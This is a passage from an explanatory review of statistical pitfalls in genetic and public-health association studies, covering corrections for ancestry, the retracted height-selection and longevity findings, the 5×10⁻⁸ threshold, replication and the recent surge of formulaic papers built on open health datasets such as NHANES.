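In 2006 Price, Patterson and colleagues proposed a correction that depends on the variant, in *Principal components analysis corrects for stratification in genome-wide association studies*. The method first searches the whole table of people and variants for the directions, or axes, along which people's DNA differs most, and gives each person a position on each axis. In Europeans, one axis often runs roughly from northwest to southeast. The method then uses these positions to predict each person's number of copies of the allele and disease status, and subtracts the predictions from the actual values. Finally,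 it tests whether the remaining differences in allele count are associated with the remaining differences in disease status.

In the worked example, the main axis would separate group A from group B. Being in group A would predict an 80% chance of carrying the allele and a 20% chance of being ill. Subtracting each group's averages from its members' values leaves a correlation of exactly zero between allele and illness.

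Price and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated studies with 500 cases and 500 controls. One population supplied 60% of the cases but 40% of the controls, and another supplied the rest. The table gives the share of variants that were significant under each method at a threshold of 0.0001.

| Type of variant | No correction | Genomic control | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect, typical frequency difference | 0.08% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
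| No effect, frequencies of 80% and 20% | 85% | 50% | 0.01% |
| Real effect | 51% | 30% | 49% |

Genomic control still gave a false positive for half of the variants whose frequencies differed greatly between populations, and it missed many real effects that the uncorrected test would have found. Correction by principal components did much better on both counts. In real data from 488 European Americans, four variants outside the LCT region appeared to be linked to the ability to digest milk. The strongest of these associations remained significant after genomic control, with λ at 1.43, but none did after correction by principal components.

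Principal components have limits too. In simulations, the correction was incomplete with fewer than about 5,000 variants, and more closely related populations required more variants, up to 100,000 for very similar ones. The method also cannot make up for missing controls. When half of the cases came from a population with no controls, the correction in effect removed those cases from the study, and the chance of detecting a real effect fell from 51% to 27%.

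### Mixed models and LD score regression

A few axes describe broad ancestry well, but they miss family relationships and some fine local differences. Mixed models handle these by using the relatedness of every pair of people in the study. Researchers first estimate how much DNA each pair shares and put the results into a table called a kinship matrix. They then fit the model

trait = effect of the variant × number of copies + background + noise

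in which the background is a random quantity that is more alike in people who share more DNA. The model therefore already expects two people from the same valley to have similar heights. A variant counts as associated only if it predicts the trait better than this general resemblance does. To the extent that shared environments follow relatedness, the background term absorbs some of their influence as well.

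By the 2010s, samples had become so large that λ was hard to interpret. If thousands of variants each have a tiny real effect on a trait, a large enough study will find raised test statistics across the genome, and λ will exceed 1 even without confounding. Dividing those statistics by λ would then discard real findings.

LD score regression tries to separate the two causes. LD stands for linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between variants that lie close together on a chromosome and so tend to pass from parent to child as a block. A variant's LD score is the sum of its squared correlations with its neighbours. A variant with many correlated neighbours is more likely to sit near one with a real effect and to pick up part of that effect, so real effects should raise the statistics of variants with high LD scores the most. Confounding by ancestry should, in theory, raise all variants about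 equally. For a study of N people and M variants, the expected statistic of a variant is

1 + N × a + (N × h² / M) × LD score

where a measures confounding and h² is the share of the differences in the trait that the variants account for. Researchers plot the statistics against the LD scores and fit a straight line. The slope reflects real effects. The intercept, the height at which the line meets an LD score of zero, should be 1 if there is no confounding.

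In a study of 50,000 people and a million variants, with an h² of 0.2 and no confounding, the expected statistic is 1.2 for a variant with an LD score of 20 and 3 for one with a score of 200. In a second study, where no variant has an effect but confounding doubles the statistics, the expected value is 2 for both variants. Genomic control would shrink the statistics in both studies, whereas LD score regression would give an intercept of 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

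### Natural selection on height

These corrections are good enough for finding individual variants in most large studies. They were less reliable when researchers added up thousands of small estimates, as they did to make claims about the evolution of height.

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the estimated effects of the alleles a person carries, counting each copy. From 2012, several teams reported that average scores for height rose from southern to northern Europe more steeply than random drift could explain, and concluded that natural selection had favoured taller people in the north. According to the review *Quantitative Human Paleogenetics*, most of them took their effect estimates from GIANT, a consortium that had combined 79 studies. By 2014 GIANT covered 253,288 people, and researchers had corrected each study's results separately with principal components.

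The finding also seemed to replicate. One team re-estimated the effects of GIANT's top 1,400 variants in 4,819 people from families with several siblings, another studied 6,307 Sardinians, and a third compared about 17,500 pairs of siblings. Researchers also used a separate method to look for alleles that had become more common in Britain over the past 2,000 years, and found that these tended to be the alleles associated with greater height.

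In 2019 two teams repeated the work with effect estimates from the UK Biobank, whose participants mostly have British ancestry. *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification* (Sohail, Maier and colleagues) tested the correlation between an allele's recent rise in Britain and the strength of its association with height. The correlation was 0.078 (p of about 10⁻⁶⁵) with GIANT's estimates and close to zero (p = 0.077) with the UK Biobank's. *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank* (Berg, Harpak and colleagues) found that the north–south gradient in scores was missing from all four versions of its UK Biobank analysis.

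The two datasets agreed closely about individual variants, but they disagreed overall because a small bias pointed the same way in many of them. Northern Europeans are taller on average, perhaps partly because of diet or other conditions. If the correction for ancestry is incomplete, any allele that is more common in the north therefore gets a slightly inflated estimate of its effect on height. Berg and colleagues confirmed that alleles more common in Britain than in Tuscany had larger estimated effects on height in GIANT than in the UK Biobank. Using such estimates to compare north and south is circular, because they already include some of the difference in height between the regions. The bias also grows faster than random error as variants are added up. Random errors in 1,000 variants largely cancel, leaving a total about 32 times the size of a typical error, while 1,000 equal errors in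 the same direction add up to 1,000 times the size of one.

The choice of participants mattered more here than the correction for ancestry. When Berg and colleagues analysed only UK Biobank participants with British ancestry, the recent-selection signal was still absent even without any correction. When Sohail and colleagues included participants of every ancestry without correction, the estimates showed the same bias as GIANT's. Even with a mixed model, the analysis of all the European participants showed a stronger association between height and alleles that had recently become more common than the analysis of British participants did. Berg and colleagues took this as a sign that some stratification remained.

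The sibling study should have been immune to stratification, and researchers had relied heavily on its agreement with GIANT. In November 2018 the team behind the study reported that a software bug had left the ancestry bias in the estimates they had released. Those estimates had contained a clue: the older of the two alleles increased height at 1,201 of 1,642 variants, though there is no obvious reason for it to do so more than half the time. After the correction it did so at 851 of 1,699 variants, almost exactly half, and the signal of selection was gone.

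LD score regression had also appeared to support selection, because the slope, and not only the intercept, was strongly positive. But Berg and colleagues found that one of the method's assumptions fails. Allele frequencies differ more between populations in regions with high LD scores, probably because natural selection removes harmful mutations there along with the DNA around them. Fewer copies of the region then contribute to later generations, which speeds up drift. Stratification can therefore increase the slope as well as the intercept.

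### What remains when siblings are compared

The variants most strongly associated with height in GIANT tended to replicate in the UK Biobank, and neither team concluded that GIANT's individual findings were wrong. Sohail and colleagues also found a small sign of selection among the most strongly associated variants. It persisted when they estimated the effects from siblings, but they were reluctant to call it real.

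Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) did a much larger sibling study, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*, which combined data from 19 studies on about 178,000 people from 77,832 groups of siblings. For each variant, they calculated the difference between each person's number of copies and the average for their sibling group. If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the average is 1.5 and the siblings score +0.5 and −0.5. They then tested whether siblings with more copies were, for instance, taller. Siblings have the same ancestors and inherit their parents' alleles at random, so stratification cannot affect the comparison.

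Howe and colleagues estimated effects on 25 traits in this way and compared them with estimates from a standard analysis of the same people. The table gives the average reduction in estimated effect for some of the traits that changed.

| Trait | Reduction in estimated effects (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 50% (18% to 82%) |
| Years of education | 47% (41% to 52%) |
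| Cognitive ability | 22% (6% to 37%) |
| Smoking | 19% (9% to 30%) |
| Height | 10% (8% to 12%) |

They found little evidence of a difference for most of the other traits, including body mass index and blood pressure. The standard analysis had already corrected for principal components, so the reductions represent what that correction missed.

Stratification explains only part of this. Parents' alleles can affect a child through the home they create, and people tend to choose partners who resemble them, which links alleles that would otherwise be independent. Both make an allele predict a trait more strongly than its own effect would. The associations with education are therefore mostly real as predictions, but about half of their strength does not come from the allele's effect on the person who carries it. Correlations between traits are affected too. In the standard analysis, the alleles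 associated with more education overlapped clearly with those associated with lower body weight (a genetic correlation of −0.32), but between siblings the correlation was only −0.05, which is not distinguishable from zero. *Mendelian imputation of parental genotypes improves estimates of direct genetic effects* applied a different family method to 39,614 people and found a correlation of only 0.49 between the standard estimates for cognitive ability and the effects of a person's own alleles.

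Howe and colleagues found strong evidence in sibling data that natural selection favored taller people. Selection therefore probably did act on height, but the very strong signals reported before 2019 came largely from stratification.

### The longevity study of 2010

Cases and controls can also differ in how a laboratory handled their DNA. In July 2010 *Science* published a genome-wide study of 1,055 centenarians and 1,267 controls by Paola Sebastiani, Thomas Perls and colleagues at Boston University. A model based on 150 variants distinguished centenarians from controls with 77% accuracy. The team had matched the two groups by ancestry and reported that 33 variants had replicated in a second sample.

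Laboratories read variants with chips, and different types of chip make different errors. The team had used several types, and had used one of them, the Illumina 610, more often for centenarians than for controls, according to ScienceInsider's *Authors of Controversial Longevity Study Discuss the Furor* (2010). At certain variants, this chip misread one copy of the rarer allele as two. Suppose 18% of people have one copy and 1% have two. The chip would show two copies in 19% of the people it tested. If a laboratory used it for a tenth of the centenarians and none of the controls, two copies would seem almost three times as common among centenarians (2.8% against 1%).

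Kári Stefánsson, who founded the Icelandic company deCODE Genetics, knew about the chip's fault. Working backwards from the published results, he calculated that using the chip for only 10% of the centenarians would have been enough to create the association, according to The New York Times' *Scientists Criticize Study on Genetics of Old Age* (2010). The paper did not report how many people were tested on each chip. When the newspaper asked, Sebastiani answered that the faulty chip had been used for 108 of the 1,055 centenarians.

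Other geneticists had become suspicious without knowing about the chip. In *Serious flaws revealed in "longevity genes" study* (Genetic Future, 2010), Daniel MacArthur pointed out that the most strongly associated variants had no associated neighbours. Nearby variants are correlated, so a real association normally shows up in a cluster of them, while one caused by misreading a variant shows up at that variant alone. He also criticised the team for skipping the standard practice of checking its top variants with a different technology.

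The replication sample had not exposed the error because the laboratory work on it had the same fault. The team later said the defective equipment had been used for 7% of the main study and 17% of the replication sample (Associated Press, *Equipment defect leads to reanalysis of gene study*, 2010).

The team retracted the paper in July 2011 but maintained that its main conclusions still held. *Science* stressed that there had been no misconduct, but it declined the corrected version, partly for lack of a reliable replication sample, according to Retraction Watch's *Sebastiani group retracts genetics of aging study from Science* (2011). The team published the new analysis elsewhere as Sebastiani, Solovieff and colleagues (2012), *Genetic Signatures of Exceptional Longevity in Humans*. Only one variant, located next to APOE, a gene already known to affect lifespan, now reached genome-wide significance.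 A new model with 281 variants classified 89% of the original sample correctly. In an independent sample, it correctly classified 60% of the long-lived people and 58% of the controls, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### Replication when the bias is shared

A replication can expose a bias only if it does not share that bias. In the worked example, a new team that recruited from both groups in the same proportions would find the false association again, while a team that recruited only from group A would correctly find no association. An AI research agent that sets aside half of its dataset to confirm a finding has the same problem as the team that recruited from both groups, because the two halves have the same mixture of people and the same measurement errors.

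Replications are therefore more useful when the suspected confounder is absent or follows a different pattern. The researchers tested the LCT variant separately in Poland and Scandinavia, where ancestry varies much less than among European Americans, and found no association with height in either. *Ancestral diversity improves discovery and fine-mapping of genetic loci for anthropometric traits* applied the same idea to GIANT. GIANT's estimates for height had a correlation of 0.125 with the main axis of ancestry within Europe. In studies of people with African ancestry and of Hispanic and Latino people, the correlations were only 0.012 and 0.007, respectively, because ancestry within those groups does not vary along the same axis.

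## The rules genome-wide studies adopted, 1996 to 2012

Correcting for ancestry required data on thousands of variants in every participant. Such data also helped with the main weakness of candidate-gene research, which was that each team chose its own gene and nobody knew how many genes and analyses other teams had tried and dropped. Geneticists began to test the whole genome at once and set a significance threshold strict enough to account for all the tests.

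### Testing every gene

In 1996 Risch and Merikangas proposed this approach in *The Future of Genetic Studies of Complex Human Diseases*, when no laboratory could yet carry it out. The usual way to search the genome without first choosing a gene was linkage analysis. Researchers collected many pairs of siblings who both had a disease and looked for places in the genome where siblings had inherited the same allele more than half the time. Linkage analysis had worked for disorders such as Huntington's disease, where one gene has a very large effect.

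Risch and Merikangas calculated how many families researchers would need to detect an allele with a modest effect. One example was an allele with a frequency of 50% that multiplies the risk of disease by 1.5 for each copy. Linkage analysis would need 17,997 families, because affected siblings would share alleles at that place 51% of the time instead of 50%. The transmission test described earlier would need 949, because parents with one copy would pass the allele to an affected child 60% of the time.

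The figure of 949 already allowed for testing every gene. Risch and Merikangas assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each and counted both alleles of every variant, for a total of a million tests. With a threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ per test, a million tests of false hypotheses have a 95% chance of producing no false positives.

Tightening the threshold from 0.05 to 5×10⁻⁸ increases the required sample only about fivefold. The sample a study needs is proportional to (a + b)², where a depends on the threshold and b on the power. For 80% power, b is 0.84, and the stricter threshold raises a from 1.96 to 5.45. A team that tested only a favourite gene at the 0.05 threshold therefore needed about a fifth as many participants, but it learned nothing about the rest of the genome.

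By the mid-2000s, manufacturers were selling chips that read hundreds of thousands of genetic variants at once. In June 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, an alliance of more than 50 British research groups, published a study that compared about 2,000 people with each of seven diseases against the same 3,000 controls. It found 24 associations at a significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁷, nine of them with Crohn's disease and none with high blood pressure. The consortium also checked 15 firmly established associations and found 13 of them in its data. As a negative control, a test where no true effect should exist, it compared its two groups of controls with each other and found few differences.

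### Where 5×10⁻⁸ comes from

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple testing, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For a million tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 5×10⁻⁸. But Risch and Merikangas assumed far more genes than the genome has (about 20,000 code for proteins) and far fewer variants, so their figure of a million tests needed a better justification.

Correcting for the total number of variants would be too strict because neighbouring variants are correlated. If two variants always occur together, testing both amounts to testing one. The correction should instead use the number of independent tests that would produce the same risk of a false positive.

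Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008), in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*, estimated this number from the consortium's controls. They labelled a random half of the controls "cases", tested 359,491 variants for differences between the halves, and noted the smallest p-value. Any association had to be false, because the labels were random. The smallest p-value was below 2.2×10⁻⁷ in 5% of 10,000 repetitions, so a threshold at that value gives a 5% risk of any false positive, as it would with about 228,000 independent tests. They then repeated the calculation with subsets of the variants to see how the number grew with the density of variants, and extrapolated to complete coverage of the genome.

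Two other estimates were close to theirs. The international HapMap project had found the equivalent of 150 independent tests in every 500,000 letters of DNA, or 900,000 across a genome of three billion letters. In 2008 Pe’er, Yelensky and Altshuler used HapMap data to estimate about a million tests for Europeans and twice as many for Africans, whose neighbouring variants are less strongly correlated.

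| Estimate | Independent tests | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| HapMap | 900,000 | 5.5×10⁻⁸ |
| Dudbridge and Gusnanto, British population | 693,138 | 7.2×10⁻⁸ |
| Pe’er and colleagues, Europeans | about 1,000,000 | 5×10⁻⁸ |
| Pe’er and colleagues, Africans | about 2,000,000 | 2.5×10⁻⁸ |

The usual threshold is a rounded figure that suits common variants in people of European ancestry. *Performing post-genome-wide association study analysis* cautions that the right value also depends on the genotyping chip and on whether researchers sequence the whole genome.

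Dudbridge and Gusnanto also argued that researchers should correct for the whole genome even if they test only part of it. Suppose someone picks one variant at random, tests it and gets a p-value of 0.05. Under the usual rules, a single test needs no correction, so the result counts as significant even though there was almost no reason to expect an association. Candidate-gene researchers had made a similar mistake whenever they used a lenient threshold because they had run only one test.

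The Wellcome Trust consortium based its threshold on the prior probability instead of the number of tests. It guessed that about ten of a million regions would have a detectable effect on a given disease, or odds of 100,000 to 1 against any one region. By the same reasoning as the false positive report probability, a power of 0.5 and a threshold of 5×10⁻⁷ then give odds of 10 to 1 that a significant finding is true. A study with a tenth of the power would need a threshold ten times stricter to reach the same odds, but small studies often used looser ones. Dudbridge and Gusnanto reported that ten of the first eleven attempts to replicate the consortium's findings had succeeded, much as odds of 10 to 1 would predict.

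They also knew of no association with a p-value below 5×10⁻⁸ that had proved false. Exceptions were bound to appear, because no significance threshold can rule out false associations caused by population stratification or faulty genotyping chips.

### What counts as a replication

Geneticists also disagreed about what a successful replication was. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group convened by the US National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute proposed criteria:

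1. The sample should be independent of the first one. The group preferred new data to splitting one strong study into two weaker ones.
2. The sample should be large enough to tell the proposed effect from no effect. Otherwise a failure means very little.
3. Researchers should test the same variant, or one almost perfectly correlated with it. Several studies had supposedly confirmed a link between the gene DTNBP1 and schizophrenia, but they had implicated different alleles.
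4. The effect should have the same direction and a similar size. *Reporting and evaluating genetic association studies* notes that some researchers may have accepted a replication even when the directions were opposite.
5. The trait should be the same or very similar, and the first analysis should use the original genetic model, which specifies, for example, whether one copy of the allele is enough to raise the risk. Studies of 5-HTTLPR had varied on this very point.
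6. The population should be similar at first. Success in a different population then adds confidence. A failure there does not refute the finding, because the variant may only be a neighbour of the one that matters, and the correlation between them can differ by ancestry.
7. Where possible, a joint analysis of both samples should give a smaller p-value than the first study did. If the first study only just reached 5×10⁻⁸ and the second is equally large, the second needs a p-value of about 0.02 or less.
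8. Researchers should check the genotyping. They should measure the most important variants again with a second technology and confirm that strongly correlated neighbours show similar associations. The longevity study of 2010 failed on both counts.
9. The report should cover every variant tested at each stage and all known attempts at replication, including failures, in enough detail for others to repeat the analysis.

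The group gave biological knowledge a much smaller role than candidate-gene researchers had. A team could use a looser threshold for variants with a known function only if it declared this before the analysis. The group warned that the temptation to invent a credible biological hypothesis afterwards "can be quite strong".

It also recommended that the journal that published a genome-wide study invite follow-up studies, perhaps within three to nine months, and print good ones that found nothing. It did not require every first report to include a replication, as long as the authors called their findings preliminary and released all the results.

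### The winner's curse

The second criterion is hard to meet because genome-wide studies, like the small candidate-gene studies before them, usually overestimate the effects they detect. Suppose an allele has a frequency of 30% and a true odds ratio of 1.10, and a genome-wide study compares 5,000 cases with 5,000 controls. To reach the significance threshold of 5×10⁻⁸, the observed odds ratio must be at least about 1.18. Chance will exaggerate the effect that much only about 1% of the time. If 300 such variants exist, the study will detect about three of them and overestimate the effect of each.

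The size of the exaggeration follows from the bell curve. Write β for the logarithm of the true odds ratio, s for the standard error of the estimate, and c for the cut-off of 5.45 standard errors. Then

average estimate among significant results = β + s × φ(c − β/s) / power

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. Here β is 0.095, s is 0.031 and the power is about 0.01, which gives an average estimate of 0.177, or an odds ratio of 1.19.

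Based on the estimated odds ratio of 1.19, a team planning a replication with 80% power at the 0.05 level would recruit about 1,200 cases and 1,200 controls. With the true odds ratio of 1.10, even a well-run study of that size would fail to replicate the real association about two times in three. Reaching 80% power would take roughly 4,000 of each. The textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* therefore recommends replication samples larger than the original estimate implies.

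Researchers can also correct the estimate by using the formula in reverse to find the true effect that would, on average, produce the published estimate. In the example, this lowers the estimate from 1.19 to 1.10. An estimate far beyond the threshold hardly changes, because it would have been significant even without good luck.

### How often the findings replicate

Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, used this correction to test whether genome-wide studies replicate as often as they should. They collected 332 papers on traits measured on a scale, such as height, whose authors had tried to replicate their findings in a second sample, but only 100 were usable. These covered 1,652 separate regions of the genome, of which 793 (48%) replicated at the 0.05 level. Without the correction, the original estimates predicted that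 1,498 would replicate.

Correcting for the winner's curse explained part of this shortfall by lowering the predicted number of replications to 888. Much of the remaining gap came from papers that looked for replication in people from a different continent, or that reported the maximum size of the replication sample although data for many variants came from fewer people. In the 39 papers with neither problem, the corrected estimates predicted 458 replications out of 707, and 457 occurred.

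This is stronger evidence than a high replication rate would be, because if many of the original findings had been false, fewer would have replicated than their estimated power predicted. But the same teams ran both stages, so a bias common to both samples could have survived, and the 39 papers are only 12% of the original collection. Papers in prestigious journals also tended to replicate more regions than their power predicted, which suggests publication bias. Zou, Zhou and colleagues (2022) found in *Accurate modeling of replication rates in genome-wide association studies* that the winner's curse often does not fully account for failed replications, and that confounding and other differences between studies also matter.

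Replication rates vary widely in comparisons across separate studies. Of 6,289 variants that had passed 5×10⁻⁸ in earlier studies of nine traits, 85% passed it again in the UK Biobank, with the same direction of effect. The rate was 95% for measured traits such as blood pressure but only 58% for diseases such as asthma. Diseases are harder to define consistently, and a biobank may contain few cases, which lowers its power. The rate for diseases rose when researchers used a looser threshold in the second study. *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets* reports that later work has found 40% of all earlier genome-wide associations again at genome-wide significance. This test is very demanding for a small effect, so an association that fails it may still be true.

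When genome-wide studies were about three years old, *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argued that their results would be as hard to replicate as those of candidate-gene studies, even with powerful designs. The paper was right that a single failure to replicate is weak evidence, but it was too pessimistic about the field. Pearson and Manolio (2008), in *How to Interpret a Genome-wide Association Study*, counted nearly 100 regions whose associations with some 40 common diseases researchers had found and replicated within two years. Few candidate-gene associations had replicated as well. Marigorta, Rodríguez and colleagues (2018), in *Replicability and prediction*, called the replicability of genome-wide findings unprecedented in the genetics of complex traits, but added that the findings were not yet useful for predicting an individual's traits.

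### Why the rules worked

The strict threshold, the large samples and the demand for replication arrived within a few years of one another, so nobody can measure how much each contributed. They also depended on one another. Applying the threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ to the small candidate-gene studies would have removed nearly all the false findings but left almost nothing to publish.

Cheap and accurate measurement probably mattered most. A chip reads hundreds of thousands of variants from a single DNA sample, and the Wellcome Trust consortium kept its error rate below 0.2%. An allele is also the same in every laboratory, so a second team knows exactly what to test. Few other fields have this advantage. Almost every study of 5-HTTLPR, for instance, had defined "stressful life events" differently.

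The chip also fixed the list of variants to test before anyone saw a result. A team could not quietly test more variants than the threshold allowed for, so readers did not need to trust its account of how many it had tried. The chip did not limit how many traits a team could test. At 5×10⁻⁸, a study of one trait has a 5% chance of a false positive, but a team that tests 100 unrelated traits should expect about five false positives. The working group saw this danger and warned against redefining a trait until the result became significant.

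No single hospital had enough patients, so research groups had to pool their samples in consortia. They had to agree on definitions and methods, which left each group less free to pick the analysis that suited it. Funders helped by building archives such as dbGaP, set up by the US National Institutes of Health, which offers summary results openly and data on individuals to approved researchers. Outsiders could then test a published claim without recruiting participants, much as the two teams did in 2019 when they compared GIANT's estimates for height with the UK Biobank's.

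Authors who ignored the rules risked having their papers rejected by journals. By late 2008, reviewers commonly asked whether a genome-wide study included evidence of replication. Journals were much less strict about reporting. Palmer and Pe'er found that at least 58% of the papers they collected left out information needed to verify the claimed replications. The findings still held up fairly well, which suggests that full reporting contributed less than the threshold and the sample sizes did. Full reporting may matter more in fields where readers cannot work out the number of tests themselves.

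### What the rules missed

The earlier example study, with 5,000 cases and 5,000 controls, would detect the odds ratio of 1.10 about 88% of the time at a threshold of 0.05, but only about 1% of the time at 5×10⁻⁸. The early genome-wide studies therefore missed most of the real effects. The Wellcome Trust study had 80% power to detect variants that multiplied the risk of disease by 1.5, but only 43% for those that multiplied it by 1.3. *Optimizing the Power of Genome-Wide Association Studies* notes that many variants with odds ratios below 1.5 stayed undetected. In *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us*, Iles (2008) concluded from simulations that the studies of the time could find an allele only if it was very common or greatly raised the risk.

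A looser threshold would have been worse, because a million independent tests at 0.05 produce about 50,000 false positives. Recruiting more people was the better remedy, so the threshold delayed the discovery of many variants by some years. The consortium also published 58 signals that fell short of its threshold, as leads for others to follow up.

Setting participants aside for replication makes the first study smaller. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* recommended pooling both stages in the final test, which finds more real associations. Palmer and Pe'er object that pooling leaves part of the first stage's winner's curse in the estimate and produces more false positives. *Model-based assessment of replicability for genome-wide association meta-analysis* describes the same choice for consortia, which must either hold some samples back or use all of them for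 discovery. Pooling seems reasonable for deciding whether an association exists, if researchers estimate its size from the second sample alone.

The benefits were also unevenly distributed. People of European ancestry made up 88% of the participants in the papers that Palmer and Pe'er analysed, and Africans less than 0.1%. The advice to replicate first in a similar population is easy to follow where large samples exist, so it may have done little to correct this imbalance.

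### From an associated region to a gene

A replicated association identifies a region of the genome, and finding the gene responsible takes further work. Neighbouring variants are correlated, which lets a chip cover the genome with relatively few of them but also makes it hard to tell which one has the effect. By 2007, several studies had linked four variants in the gene FGFR2 to breast cancer. Because people who carry one of the four alleles tend to carry the others, researchers could not tell from the associations alone which variant affected risk, or whether an unmeasured fifth variant was responsible for all four associations.

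*Child Development and Molecular Genetics* reports that more than 80% of the associations from genome-wide studies lie outside the DNA that codes for proteins. A variant there may change how active a gene is, and that gene may not be the nearest one.

Studying other populations can narrow the search, because the correlations between variants differ by ancestry. Data from West Africa helped researchers confine the association between TCF7L2 and type 2 diabetes to a smaller region. Researchers then have to sequence the region and test in the laboratory what each candidate variant does. The working group advised against doing much of this expensive work until the association had replicated conclusively.

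## False associations from biobanks and public health data, 2021 to 2026

The threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ suits a study in which a genotyping chip fixes the list of tests in advance. Health surveys and hospital databases hold hundreds of other variables, such as diet, blood chemistry and income, for which there is no agreed list of tests. Many of these datasets are free to download. In the early 2020s, the number of papers reporting a single association from such data rose steeply, and many of them used the old threshold of 0.05.

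### One survey and 341 papers

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a US government survey that aims to interview and examine about 10,000 people in each two-year round. A recent round had more than 700 variables, and free software packages can fetch and analyse the data. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two literature databases for titles that mentioned NHANES, an association or correlation, and a population or cross-sectional study. They found 341 papers, published from January 2014 to 9 October 2024, that linked one factor to one health condition. Journals published about 4 a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. The search was narrow, so it must have missed many similar papers with other titles.

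The design resembles that of a candidate-gene study. Each paper tested one factor, such as vitamin D, usually adjusted for a few background variables such as age and smoking, and made no correction for the tests that other teams had run on the same data. Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers, all reporting a significant association. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 as one set of tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, here to 5%, even if the tests are correlated. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one, at position k, that satisfies

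p ≤ 0.05 × k / (28 × 3.93)

where 3.93 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/28. Everything up to that position passes. The 13th p-value was 0.002, below its limit of 0.0059, but the 14th was 0.008, above its limit of 0.0064. So 13 associations survived, including those with blood cadmium and poor dental health, and 15 did not.

The p-values also look suspicious. Thirteen of the 28 were between 0.02 and 0.05. About 15% of significant p-values should fall in that range if all the associations were real and each study had 80% power, and 60% should if none were real. The observed share, 46%, is closer to 60% than to 15%.

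Thirteen surviving associations is probably too many, since the correction allowed only for published associations and nobody knows how many others researchers tried. The correction also doesn't address confounding. Poor people in the United States tend to have worse diets, worse teeth and more depression, so almost any marker of poverty will be associated with depression in a large enough survey. Vitamin D's link with depression, which did not survive the correction, has this problem too. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of NHANES in which the link disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. It also identifies three papers that reported the link without this adjustment. Those three had 30 citations in total, and the adjusted analysis had two.

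Researchers also chose which years to analyse. Suchak and colleagues examined 14 papers on an index of inflammation calculated from blood-cell counts, and only four used all the years available. Two papers tested the index against diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had the data from 1999 to 2020. The ten rounds from 1999 to 2018 alone contain 55 different runs of consecutive rounds, and the choice of age group or sex adds more possible analyses. Some teams may have had a good reason, such as a background variable measured only in certain years, but the papers did not give one. Selective use of years is therefore evidence that a specification search was possible, but it does not prove that one took place.

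Some teams published the same association repeatedly. Maupin and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that duplicated another paper's factor, outcome and population. The number of these duplicates rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in a single year linked chronic kidney disease to a score for diet and lifestyle. All six used data from the same survey, so at best they reproduced one another's results rather than replicating them in independent data.

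### Growth in other datasets

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) counted papers that mentioned any of 36 health datasets. It used the counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would mention each dataset in later years, and flagged nine datasets whose 2025 counts were above the forecast's margin of error.

| Dataset | Contents | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
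|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER | US deaths and other public health statistics | 17.4 |
| TriNetX | Hospital records | 8.0 |
| FAERS | Reports of side effects sent to the US drug regulator | 5.6 |
| FinnGen | Genetic and health data from Finland | 5.5 |
| Global Burden of Disease | Estimates of illness and death by country | 3.2 |
| CHARLS | A survey of older people in China | 2.9 |
| NHANES | US health survey | 2.4 |
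| UK Biobank | Genetic and health data from Britain | 2.3 |
| MIMIC | US intensive-care records | 2.3 |

Together the nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Papers mentioning "genomics", the team's comparison, grew by a factor of only 1.4. Titles also became more alike. In 2025, 69% of the titles of papers on CDC WONDER contained "trends", up from 20% in 2022. These are counts of papers, not false findings, and some of the growth has innocent causes, such as new data in the UK Biobank.

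Doctors, patients and others send reports to FAERS voluntarily, and researchers compare how often an event appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about other drugs. This can give a useful early warning, as it did for the diabetes drug pioglitazone and bladder cancer. But it can also mislead, as when one paper presented pulmonary hypertension as a side effect of sildenafil, which doctors prescribe to treat that condition. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist who has studied the surge in FAERS papers, gave this example in Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). He added that such papers are useless but hard to retract because they are probably "not fake".

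Spick and colleagues compare the surge with the many unreliable results published earlier in genomics. They suggest that strict thresholds, meta-analysis, preregistration and reporting standards could help again, but that open data, which helped genetics, may now make the problem worse. They recommend controlled access with compulsory preregistration. Controlled access alone seems unlikely to be enough, because only licensed institutions can use TriNetX and the number of papers using it still grew eightfold.

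### What is known about AI's part

None of these studies measured how many of the papers were produced with AI. Suchak and colleagues suspected AI-assisted workflows and paper mills, which are organisations that sell manuscripts to academics, but did not attribute individual papers to either. Spick and colleagues acknowledged that they could not distinguish paper mills from many separate people using language models.

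The timing only partly fits the suspicion. When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, the yearly number of single-factor NHANES papers was already several times its earlier average. Software packages and pressure to publish could have started the surge without it. Authors at Chinese institutions led 292 of the 316 papers from 2021 to 2024, and Suchak and colleagues mention publication incentives in China as a possible reason. The growth in TriNetX papers came mainly from the United States.

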